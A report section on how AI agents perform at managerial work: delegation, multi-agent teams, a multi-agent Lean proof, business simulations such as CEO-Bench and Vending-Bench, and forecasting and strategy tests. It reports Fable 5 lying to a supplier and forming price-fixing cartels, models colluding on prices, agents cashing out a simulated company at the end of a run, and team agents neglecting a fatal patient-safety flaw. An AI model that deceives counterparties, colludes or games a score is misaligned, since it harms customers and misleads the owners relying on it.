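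Some failures came from the division of labour. In one case the fix needed a parameter that was missing from the reports, so the manager could not have planned for it, and the pair succeeded only when the worker added it on its own initiative. Liu got the best result, 64% of 50 problems solved, by letting the worker use its judgement on the first attempt and then requiring it to follow corrections exactly. The pair solved 52% when the worker had to follow orders throughout and 54% when it could use its judgement throughout. Liu points out that identical set-ups can differ by ten points on samples this small, so the ranking is only suggestive.

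Liu attributes this to developers training models to do whole jobs alone, so that the models don't readily delegate or stick to a narrow brief. This is plausible, but Liu didn't train a model differently to test it. Another difference from the GPT-5 experiment may matter more. In Liu's set-up, an ordinary program fixed the order of the stages and capped the number of rounds, so the manager only had to decide whether it needed more answers and whether the result was good enough. The GPT-5 manager had to choose from all the available actions at every step. Companies have also tried looser arrangements, including an AI "CEO" that supervised an AI shopkeeper.

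### Diffusion of responsibility

Dividing up a job can also leave nobody looking at the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

In one job the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program could not meet both targets, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents knew both targets and had to choose between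 them.

The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agent's. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less for two weaker models. Running a hospital with the teams' programs was cheaper, but the transcripts suggest that often no agent had deliberately chosen to catch fewer cases in exchange for lower costs.

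The project manager had given each programmer one module. Agents in the Mythos Preview teams were less likely than a single agent to run the assembled program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. Some treated the problem as somebody else's job. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

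In a regression across all five models, the single agent's programs caught 24 points more cases than the team's. When the regression controlled for whether anyone had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The pattern held less well in another task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

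Several obvious managerial remedies failed on the sepsis task. Review by other programmers, the project manager or dedicated reviewers did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not work, nor did requiring them to take safety concerns to the project manager. Companies normally handle exceptions through escalation, but a programmer who never runs the whole program doesn't see the problems that need escalating.

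Teams did best when one programmer served as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and permission to change any file, and the project manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Their catch rate was 32 points higher than that of ordinary teams. The written requirements alone added 15 points without making the agents test more, so they probably worked by making each programmer more cautious. The combination was also the most reliable remedy on the news recommender, and an independent ethics lead helped teams that wrote consulting proposals.

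The safety lead resembles Block's directly responsible individuals and suggests that a company that replaces managers with shared information still needs someone with authority over the result, since giving every agent access to the shared files wasn't enough in the sepsis task.

Better models alone may not solve this. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the news recommender, so a company can't predict a team's behavior from one agent's behavior or from the team's results on a different job. The study covered only Claude models.

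### A thousand agents on one proof

Much larger teams have succeeded in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had known to be true since 1995. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days using the proof language Lean. A researcher sometimes told them what to do first, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

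Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform that keeps a single graph of mathematical statements, each linked to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent can split a statement into parts or look up which parts are ready to work on. Contributors can also search for existing results and reuse them instead of proving them again, according to Columbia's DAPLab (2026). In Malone and Crowston's terms, the graph is a complete list of the dependencies, which few human managers have.

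Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, then repeated the exercise with one lead agent, 999 helpers and no researcher directing them. They replaced Prove2Me with ordinary tools, chiefly a shared database in which agents claimed tasks and left notes. The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

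No human manager could have 999 direct reports. If the lead had divided its time evenly, each helper would have had about 1.7 minutes over the whole run. The helpers needed so little because they got most of what they needed from the database. This arrangement is close to what Dorsey and Botha describe, and it is the best evidence so far that shared records can replace layers of managers.

The team still had a lead, and that may have mattered. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a software project that began with agents of equal status claiming tasks through a shared file, an arrangement that failed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents work together efficiently when they use each other like tools, with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to work as lasting peers with no clear hierarchy.

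Several features of the proof made it unusually easy to coordinate. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, so no manager has to judge whether a helper's work is good enough. The pieces also have to fit together, because the final theorem counts as proved only when everything it depends on is proved. The sepsis teams, by contrast, finished with eight sound modules that didn't work as a whole. The proof's goal never changed or competed with another goal, such as cost. No step had to wait for a person, whereas people were the bottleneck in the GPT-5 simulations.

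Mathematicians had also supplied the plan. Both runs followed a known proof, and TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes verification as easier than discovery. Martin and colleagues gave their 1,000 agents 59 intermediate milestones and 47 reusable results from the first run. Much of the manager's first task, breaking the goal into pieces, was therefore done before the lead started. This help and a newer model also make it hard to tell how much of the speed came from the larger team.

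Lean can check a proof, but agents can still spend days trying to prove a false statement. In the first run, other agents usually checked each statement before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. Agents also corrected each other's time estimates. One had estimated a few days for a lemma, and another noticed that it depended on a result that was expected to take months.

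Agents could divide up the ledgers in a month-end close, and a program could catch most of the mismatches, because the accounts have to balance and each entry should have a document behind it. A product launch has at least as many dependencies, but no program can check a week beforehand whether the advertising matches what the product does. A person or an agent has to compare the two and have the authority to change either one.

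## Allocating resources and setting priorities

Some resource allocation is reactive, such as turning down a request that would exceed a department's budget. Setting the budget and deciding which claims on it come first are much harder.

Suppose a software company doubles its advertising in January. It pays for the adverts at once, but the new customers pay monthly, and the company may not know until spring how many of them will stay. It can't see how satisfied they are, only who complains and who cancels. If more people sign up than the servers can handle, the service slows down for existing customers too, so the right advertising budget depends on the server budget. A rival may launch a better product in February, which would make January's results a poor guide to March.

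The company therefore has to deal with delayed effects, hidden information, interacting choices and a changing environment. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem faced almost none of these difficulties.

### A software company simulated for 500 days

Princeton researchers Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) built *CEO-Bench*, a simulation with all of these difficulties. It puts an AI agent in charge of a fictional subscription software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. Each week the agent can use 34 tools any number of times to set prices, buy adverts, fund product development, add server capacity, pay for customer support or negotiate with large customers. It can also search 19 database tables of orders, payments, support tickets and similar records. The score is the cash left on day 500. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

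The market consists of 26 groups of customers, and the agent has to pay for market research to discover the ones it doesn't know about. Every customer has a private budget and a private minimum standard of quality, which rises with the price. On each billing day, the customer in effect works out a surplus for every plan on offer:

surplus = perceived quality − quality required at that price.

The customer takes the affordable plan with the largest surplus, or cancels if no plan has a positive surplus. Perceived quality depends on the product itself and on outages, unresolved support problems, usage limits and in-product adverts. The agent can't see these scores and has to infer them from cancellations, complaints and sales talks. An agent that cuts support spending therefore saves money today but may see little harm until the next billing day, up to a month later.

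Choices interact mainly through the servers and the company's reputation. When usage exceeds server capacity, the simulator calculates an overload, which is usage divided by capacity, minus 1. If customers use 12 million units a day on servers built for 10 million, the overload is 0.2. Overload lowers quality for everyone and makes outages more likely. Unhappy customers then damage the company's reputation, so each advertising dollar brings in fewer new customers. An advertising campaign that attracts more customers than the servers can handle can therefore make the next campaign less effective.

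The market also changes as customers' tastes drift and demand follows an economic cycle that the agent learns about late. A rival copies the company and launches improvements at irregular intervals. Each launch raises customers' expectations by at least a fifth, and sometimes half, of the general improvements the company has built up that the rival has not yet matched. Improvements aimed at a single customer group are harder for the rival to copy in full.

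### Most runs ended in bankruptcy

The researchers revised their results in July 2026. They ran 16 models three times each and compared them with a fixed rule, a short program that doesn't use AI. The table shows selected results.

| Model | Final cash in best run | Bankrupt runs (of 3) | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 | 294 |
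| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 | 401 |
| Fixed rule | $15.8 million | – | 500 |

Only the top three models finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with, and none of them beat the rule. Across all 16 models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Three other models never went bankrupt but lost money slowly, and their best runs all ended below $400,000.

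Best runs overstate the agents' performance. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, an average of about $3.8 million if a bankruptcy counts as zero. A company using it would get only one run, and these results suggest that run would most likely fail.

The score, which is based on final cash, also ignores whether the company still has customers. GPT-5.6 Sol gained customers faster than the other two successful models, then let the number fall to zero by day 420. Opus 4.8 had none left by the middle of its best run. Only Fable 5 still had a business at the end, with a fairly small customer base that it kept into the final week. An agent that knows the game stops on day 500 has good reason to stop investing and collect what it can, because it is scored on final cash. The owners of a real company run this way would be left with cash but no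 business. CEO-Bench sets the company's goal in advance, so it tests planning and prediction more than judgement about what each outcome is worth.

### What the better agents did

The stronger agents learned more about their market. Each customer group responded best to one advertising channel, and the agent had to work out which one from past sales. Choosing at random would have put 20% of the money into the best channel. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 put in a larger share than that, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 put in a smaller one.

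Every week, the agent had to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. The early forecasts of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were also much more accurate than those of the three weak models, because these two models wrote their own analysis programs. On day 231, Opus 4.8 grouped customers by joining date and plan, found that cancellation rates ranged from 3% to 100% across the groups, and used those rates to predict the next week's revenue. Near the end of its best run, Fable 5 listed when each batch of customers would pay and calculated the final balance under several cancellation rates.

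The models differed most in how they spent their development money. Fable 5 put 88% of it into improvements for particular customer groups, and Opus 4.8 put in 51%. GLM 5.1 put in 19% and Grok 4.20 only 11%, so most of their development money went to improvements the rival could easily match.

Good agents also let their cash fall for a while. In its best run, Fable 5 spent its balance down from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 and recovered the money much later. Its notes show that it was still trying new ways to manage the company late in the run. Claude Opus 4.7 responded to trouble by spending less, waiting and protecting its cash. This is sensible in any single bad week, but over 500 days it left the company with too few customers to cover its costs, and Opus 4.7's best run ended with about $71,000.

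These comparisons come from a handful of runs, and the researchers looked for the differences after they knew which agents had won. One measure of planning is just how often the word "if" appears in an agent's notes. The link between targeted development and success is more convincing, because the simulator's rules explain why such development should help.

### How fair the fixed rule is

The winning rule is simple and almost entirely reactive. It offers three plans at $12, $25 and $55 and never changes the prices. It targets one customer group, spending $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to it. Each week it moves server capacity up or down one step to suit recent usage, and if cash falls to $100,000 it stops all optional spending.

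The difficult part was choosing the settings, and here the rule had two advantages over the agents. The researchers ran 24 versions of it for the full 500 days and reported the best one, using the same random seed (the number that starts the simulator's sequence of chance events) as for the agents. A chief executive can't replay the same period to find the best settings. The researchers also had the rule advertise on the best channel for its customers, which the agents had to discover for themselves.

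The rule's steady spending on one group of customers was enough to beat everything the agents tried. An agent could have done the same with fewer tools and far less analysis, had it known which group to pick. But the rule's $15.8 million is not an estimate of what an ordinary cautious manager would have earned, and no person played the game for comparison. The researchers also make a loose estimate that a perfect player could reach about $2.2 billion. They assume that the company wins and keeps nearly every customer in the market, and then cut the resulting $4.5 billion by about half to allow for friction.

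Much higher figures from the first version of the study, in June, still circulate. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* gives best runs of $47.15 million for Fable 5, $27.8 million for Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5, all above the rule. By July, the best result for GPT-5.5 had fallen to about $33,000, and the study no longer included the finding that three models beat the rule.

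The rule earned $15.76 million in both versions, so the simulated market probably stayed much the same and the results probably changed because of how the agents ran. Chen and colleagues noted in June that Fable 5 had refused to continue one of its runs, and that Opus 4.8 had handled some of its requests in the other two. That might explain part of the drop in Fable 5's result, but not the drop in GPT-5.5's. The software around a model also matters a great deal. When the researchers ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, both programming tools, the models took fewer actions per simulated day and earned less. A fourfold difference between two models on this test may therefore have little to do with the models themselves.

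Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have since superseded the ones in the table. The results fairly represent mid-2026 but are a poor basis for saying what agents cannot do now.

### Agents against finance professionals

In March 2026, *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* introduced EnterpriseArena, a simulation that a person also attempted. An agent acts as chief financial officer of a consumer lending company for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers, who owe $10,000 each on average. The agent can close the books to check the company's finances, buy forecasts and market information, raise money from investors or lenders, or do nothing. New money takes one to six months to arrive. The economy goes through good and bad periods, and an agent whose cash drops below zero scores zero.

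For the companies that survive, the score is

5 × last twelve months' revenue + cash − $5,000 × number of tool calls.

Two finance professionals, one with more than eight years of experience and the other with more than 14, played under the same conditions as the agents. Both survived all 132 months, with an average score of $152.2 million. The best of 11 AI models, Qwen3.5-9B, survived in 80% of its runs and averaged $78.8 million, while GPT-5.4 ran out of cash in every run.

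The charge for tool calls hardly affects this comparison, since Qwen3.5-9B made about 2.2 calls a month, which cost roughly $1.5 million over the whole game. The gap came from fundraising. The professionals built up a large cash reserve in the first 20 months, while conditions were good. Most of the agents that failed did so between months 40 and 60, when conditions turned bad, but the professionals survived on their reserve. The professionals raised $207 million on average, against $92 million for Qwen3.5-9B, and 75% of their attempts succeeded, against 24%. Raising money made up only 3.4% of their actions. They spent nearly all the rest closing the books, so they knew how the company stood when they asked for money.

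The agents failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 looked around in the first month and then did nothing on 99% of its turns, while its information went out of date. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger relative of the best agent, repeatedly bought forecasts but never closed the books, and put off raising money until it had almost run out of cash.

Purely reactive management fails if a finance chief waits for a cash shortage before raising money, because the new money may take six months to arrive. A rule with an earlier trigger, such as raising money whenever the reserve falls below a year of spending, might work, but someone who has thought about downturns would have to set the level. Both professionals had presumably worked through some downturns.

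Two people are a small sample, and their scores varied. Oddly, a small model also scored almost five times as high as a related model more than 40 times its size. Either the scores depend more on a few good habits than on general ability, or five runs per model are too few to rank the models. A later version of the study covered 23 models and four kinds of agent software. Only 15.4% of the trials survived to the end, and larger models still did not reliably do better than small ones.

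Two other tests share the name CEO-Bench. *Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026) describes one that covers financial and operational work in the files of a fictional sleep-products company. In the other, from *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model has to move capital between business units after reading conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing. Dai, Peng and colleagues tested small or old models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ran each scenario once, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

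Dai and colleagues' labels for the failures are more useful. In "single-advisor capture", the plan follows one executive and ignores the others. "Conservative default" means making timid changes whenever the evidence is mixed. GPT-5.4's long inactivity in EnterpriseArena looks like an extreme case. "Historical amnesia" means forgetting earlier decisions, for example by giving more money to a unit that is already struggling to spend what it has. Dai and colleagues also found that models that engaged more with the conflicting advice tended to produce less decisive plans, as human committees sometimes do.

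### Vending machines

A simulation of a much smaller business has a longer record of results from successive models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes how the agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The agent starts with $500, and its score is the average final balance over five runs.

Scores on Vending-Bench 2 rose through late 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro overtook Claude Sonnet 4.5, the previous clear leader, and then levelled off. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* lists the leaders in spring 2026 as Claude Sonnet 4.6 with $7,204, GPT-5.4 with $6,144 and GPT-5.3-Codex with $5,940. Gemini 3 Pro, the oldest of the top five, had $5,478. Claude Fable 5, which is far more capable than any of these at most tasks, later averaged about $5,700. The test's makers estimated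 that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, so the models could still have earned much more. They had become able to keep the business going for a whole year, but then stopped getting much better at making money from it.

Agents earned more in a competitive version of the simulation. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a vending machine against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on a simulated San Francisco street, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This figure isn't comparable with the others because the three models could email each other and began by coordinating their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

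A cash score also doesn't show how an agent made the money. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a post by the test's maker, Andon Labs, describes how Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a rival distributor had quoted a lower price. In other business simulations at the company, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. A human manager who fixed prices in the United States could go to prison, but a final balance doesn't show the offence or the risk. In Vending-Bench, an AI model plays the suppliers, and The Decoder reports that the Princeton team thought such a supplier could reward an agent for promises that no real one would believe. Chen and colleagues' simulation avoids this problem because fixed formulas decide how customers respond to an offer.

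### Choosing experiments

AI agents do far better at another allocation problem, deciding how to use computing time in AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model and predicting people's preferences. For each task, the model had 40 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. It decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same separate AI coder did the programming in every run, so the results measure how well the model used its 40 hours rather than how well it codes.

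The researchers recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts tried each task, with the same coder and the same budget of chip time, and without AI help in designing experiments or reading the results. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt on each task as their standard and calculated

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed ÷ chip hours the model needed,

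with both measured at the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Because two runs rarely finish level, the comparison uses the final score of whichever did worse.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Models' speed at reaching a good result is therefore improving faster than their ability to go beyond it.

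The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to count random variation as an improvement. None of the 540 AI submissions that the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the human ones did either.

### Why agents do well at one and badly at the other

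Opus 5.5 is newer than any model in the Princeton study, which could explain some of the contrast. But Opus 4.8 was tested on both. Its multiplier on the research tasks was 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, roughly level with the best human attempts. In CEO-Bench it went bankrupt in one run and made $2.4 million in its best, less than a sixth of what the fixed rule earned. These results can't show the size of the gap, because the research tasks compare the model with human experts and CEO-Bench compares it with a program tuned on the simulator. They do make it unlikely that the age of the models explains all of the contrast.

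The research tasks give much better feedback. Scores typically take under ten minutes to produce, contain little noise and closely predict the final result. A failed experiment uses some chip time but leaves the problem unchanged, whereas a failed price rise in CEO-Bench drives away customers, and their bad opinion of the company makes the next attempt harder. The research tasks also have no rivals who copy good ideas, and they don't involve several budgets that affect one another.

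Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the feedback matters. In variants of four tasks, they told the model that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and gave it no way to check its progress. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant. It may also exaggerate the model's weakness relative to people, because the human experts could see their scores and would probably have done worse without them too. Still, the drop is large, and an older model, Opus 4.5, lost a similar share.

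The Princeton researchers also tried removing the rival, which made the game significantly easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This suggests that competition causes much of the difficulty. When they cut the game to 50 days and told the agents so, no model finished with more money than it started with, so the long horizon is not the only obstacle. The short game is hard to interpret, though, because customers pay only once a month and even Fable 5's best full-length run was well below $1 million on day 30. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 made a profit over 50 days in the first version of the study, so a profit was possible in that version.

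Research and business also require someone to decide which problems to fund. TasteVal doesn't test this, because the researchers had already picked the problems. Anthropic tested this kind of choice with TASTE, in which a model sees 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and picks the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Guessing would match the preferred answers 50% of the time, and human researchers match them about 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, matched 60% at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at its lowest.

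The human figure was measured after the researchers had discussed their ratings and discarded the ones they felt unsure about. Before that, they agreed with other researchers only 53% of the time. When a model disagrees with experts about priorities, the model may be wrong, but the experts may also disagree with each other. Nobody finds out which research proposal was the better choice until someone has done the work, and often nobody carries out the rejected one.

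A company can make some of its choices more like the research tasks by running small trials. A retailer can try different advertising mixes in different towns for a month, compare sales and let an agent shift the money. The trial costs little, the results come soon, and a poor mix in one town doesn't harm the others. Agents may already be better than most people at running a long series of such trials, if the retailer checks that the sales figures measure what it cares about. But the retailer can't test warehouse sizes this way. It has to choose one, wait two years and live with the result, and agents have a much worse record at that kind of decision.

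## Choosing goals, strategy and vision

A retailer choosing the size of a warehouse has to forecast demand and decide how bad it would be to turn customers away, compared with paying for a half-empty building. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb call the first task prediction, which means estimating how likely each outcome is, and the second judgement, which means deciding how much each outcome is worth.

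Suppose a company is considering a launch that has a 70% chance of success. Success would earn it $10 million and failure would cost it $20 million. In millions, the expected value is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1,

so the company should go ahead. Then a director points out that a failed launch would also damage the company's name, and the board decides that this harm is worth another $10 million. The expected value becomes

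0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2,

and the board should cancel. The forecast is the same in both cases. When failure costs 20, the launch is worthwhile if its chance of success is above two-thirds, and when failure costs 30, the chance has to be above 75%. A good forecaster can tell the board which side of the line the launch is on, but only after the board has drawn the line.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that AI makes prediction cheaper, which makes judgement more valuable. Executives benefit from this only if AI can't take over judgement as well.

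### How close AI is to expert forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular contests between AI bots and professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

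Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also matters a lot, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. A company that averaged whatever forecasting tools it had could do much worse than the headline result.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports a similar result on a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters, after writing a year earlier that they couldn't compete. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the new view is consistent with the Metaculus scores.

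Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises an objection that matters more for strategy. Good Judgment sells forecasts by people, so it has a stake in whether AI can match them. It points out that some of the Institute's questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be settled from databases, whereas its own clients ask about new situations with little data. It also says nobody has checked whether the top systems make their own forecasts or mostly combine market prices.

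A company's question about its own launch is of that kind. There is no market forecast for it, few similar cases exist, and the answer depends on what the company does next. These questions are also hard for people, though, and human experts may be no better at them than AI. AI now forecasts public questions about as well as professionals do, but there is little evidence on how the two compare on a company's private questions.

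### Whether judgement can be delegated

An AI agent could estimate how much a board dislikes failure from its past decisions. Suppose every proposed launch was worth 10 if it succeeded, and the board turned down one with a 70% chance of success but approved one with an 80% chance. The rejection implies that the board counted failure as a loss of more than 23.3 (10 × 0.7 / 0.3), and the approval implies a loss of less than 40 (10 × 0.8 / 0.2).

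The agent can now act for the board in many cases. It can approve a launch with an 85% chance and reject one with a 65% chance, because those decisions are the same at any cost between 23.3 and 40. At 75%, the break-even cost is 30, which falls inside that range, so the agent should ask the board. Each reply narrows the range, so the agent has to ask less often. Few boards could state this cost themselves, so the agent might apply the board's preferences more consistently than the directors do.

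This method can go wrong because past choices reflect forecasts as well as values. If the directors turned down the first launch because they privately put its chances at 50%, their choice shows only that they counted failure as a loss of more than 10. The agent would then overestimate how much they fear failure. A record of the directors' reasons would help separate their forecasts from their values. This fits the earlier finding that models handled new exceptions better after training on people's reasons as well as their decisions.

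Cases where nobody has a preference yet are harder. For example, a gambling company might offer a toymaker a large fee to license its characters for slot machines. The toymaker's past launches show how much it dislikes losing money, but little about whether it would accept this offer. The directors may disagree, and some may not know what they think until they have argued about it.

A model might often correctly predict what the directors would decide after a long discussion, which is an argument for delegating the decision. But if the directors form their preference during the discussion, the model can't discover it beforehand. And if the board skips the discussion and adopts the prediction, nobody finds out whether it was correct.

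Once the board has decided about the slot machines, an agent can use that decision to handle the next gambling company. Judgement is therefore easiest to delegate where a company makes the same kind of decision many times, as with pricing, credit limits and small launches. Choosing goals is much harder to delegate, because a company may reconsider its purpose only once in a decade.

*Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, distinguishes the strategic tasks AI can do from the discretion organisations give it. Whether companies delegate depends partly on whether they can check the result. A board could sensibly keep a decision for itself, even one an AI would usually get right, if the board could not tell when the AI was wrong.

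### AI-written business plans

Strategy combines prediction and judgement, and researchers have tested AI on it in several ways. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, began with ten business plans submitted to a European startup accelerator, a programme that gives young companies money and advice. The accelerator had accepted five and rejected five. They gave GPT-3.5, already an old model, each entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan, including the solution, the market and how to reach customers.

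They then recruited 250 people with investment experience, who rated all ten plans without knowing who had written them. Each rater saw either the entrepreneur's or the AI's version of each plan, chosen at random. An AI had corrected the grammar and spelling in the entrepreneurs' versions so that polish alone wouldn't decide the result.

GPT-3.5's plans scored 0.14 standard deviations higher, and raters were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend them for the accelerator, from a base of 57%. The whole gain came from the weaker plans, which the accelerator had rejected. GPT-3.5's versions of those scored 0.29 standard deviations higher, while its versions of accepted plans scored no differently.

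In a second study, GPT-3.5 scored 138 plans from a startup competition on the same ten criteria as the investors who had judged them. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with the investors' average scores. Individual investors agreed less with one another than the AI did with their average, but this comparison favors the AI because averaging several investors' scores removes much of the noise in them. Agreement was strongest on the plans' finances and weakest on how innovative they were.

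Both studies measured what investors thought of the plans, and neither tracked whether the startups succeeded. In the first study, the entrepreneurs had already chosen which problem was worth solving, which is the part of the work closest to goal-setting. Current models would surely write better plans than GPT-3.5, but using one would not remove either limitation.

### A battery company with two technologies

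Besides writing a plan, a strategist has to commit money and deal with the results. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation. The player runs a battery maker for eight simulated years. At the start, an established technology brings in about 80% of revenue, and a new one, supercapacitors, brings in the rest.

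Every year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a limited research budget between the two technologies. Research on supercapacitors lowers profits now and may take years to pay off. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts into sales of the established batteries. The player is fired if sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year or stay more than 20% short for over three years, or if the division loses money three years in a row.

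Allen and McDonald renamed the company, the technologies and the markets in the simulation because the models might have read how to win it. When they asked six models about the simulation by its real name, four could explain it in detail, but none gave useful advice when asked about the renamed version.

The models were compared with 249 MBA students on their first attempts. Models from 2022 and 2023 did much worse than the students. Several from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the students' average, including o3-mini, which did best, and Claude Sonnet 4. The trend then reversed, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 did worse than the students. The students' scores are only a rough standard, because their course covered this kind of dilemma and they played at home, unsupervised.

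The newer models earned high profits from the established batteries but neglected supercapacitors. GPT-5 proposed pausing all research on the new technology because it would take too long to pay off. Allen and McDonald see this as a bias toward exploiting the existing business.

It could also be a difference in judgement. The simulation doesn't specify whether players should pursue profit, revenue or growth in the new technology. Allen and McDonald gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from supercapacitors, each scaled from 0 (the worst run) to 1 (the best). The invented scores below show how much the weights matter.

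| Player | Profit | Revenue | Supercapacitor revenue | Score with equal weights | Score with 80% on profit, 10% on each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects the old business | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Balances the two | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An owner who planned to close the company after eight years would prefer the first player. Equal weights are reasonable for a company that is meant to last, but someone has to choose the weights, and the models had no information about that choice.

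Allen and McDonald instructed the models to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping existing markets profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better with this instruction but still trailed the lighter models that had not received it, so a misunderstood goal explains only part of their weakness. With the instruction, o3-mini spent too much on supercapacitors and lost its job early, whereas it had balanced the two businesses better without it.

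The rankings also depended on the rules. In an easier version, where players can't be dismissed, GPT-5.2 came first and o3-mini fell back. Much of o3-mini's original lead had come from cautious pricing that kept it from being dismissed. It often invested very little in supercapacitors and finished with about $50 million in revenue from them. Its win is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than it first seems.

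All these models now have successors, which may not share the bias. In the 500-day software company simulation, Claude Fable 5 let its cash fall early to pay for later growth, although Claude Opus 4.7 kept hoarding cash. A good score can also mislead in another way. In a 2024 simulation at the University of Cambridge, GPT-4o ran a company better than most of the human players, but the simulated board dismissed it. A player of Back Bay Battery can likewise make good profits and lose the job over poor sales forecasts.

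*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) objects more generally that simulations don't test foresight about a truly uncertain future, because their designers already know the payoffs. Past business decisions are no better as a test, because a model may have read how they turned out. The Metaculus contests avoid both problems by asking about events that haven't happened yet, but they test only prediction.

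### Strategies that go against the evidence

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that AI is unsuited to strategy because new ideas often begin with a belief that goes beyond the evidence or even against it, whereas a good forecaster matches beliefs to the available evidence. They call this gap between belief and evidence a data-belief asymmetry.

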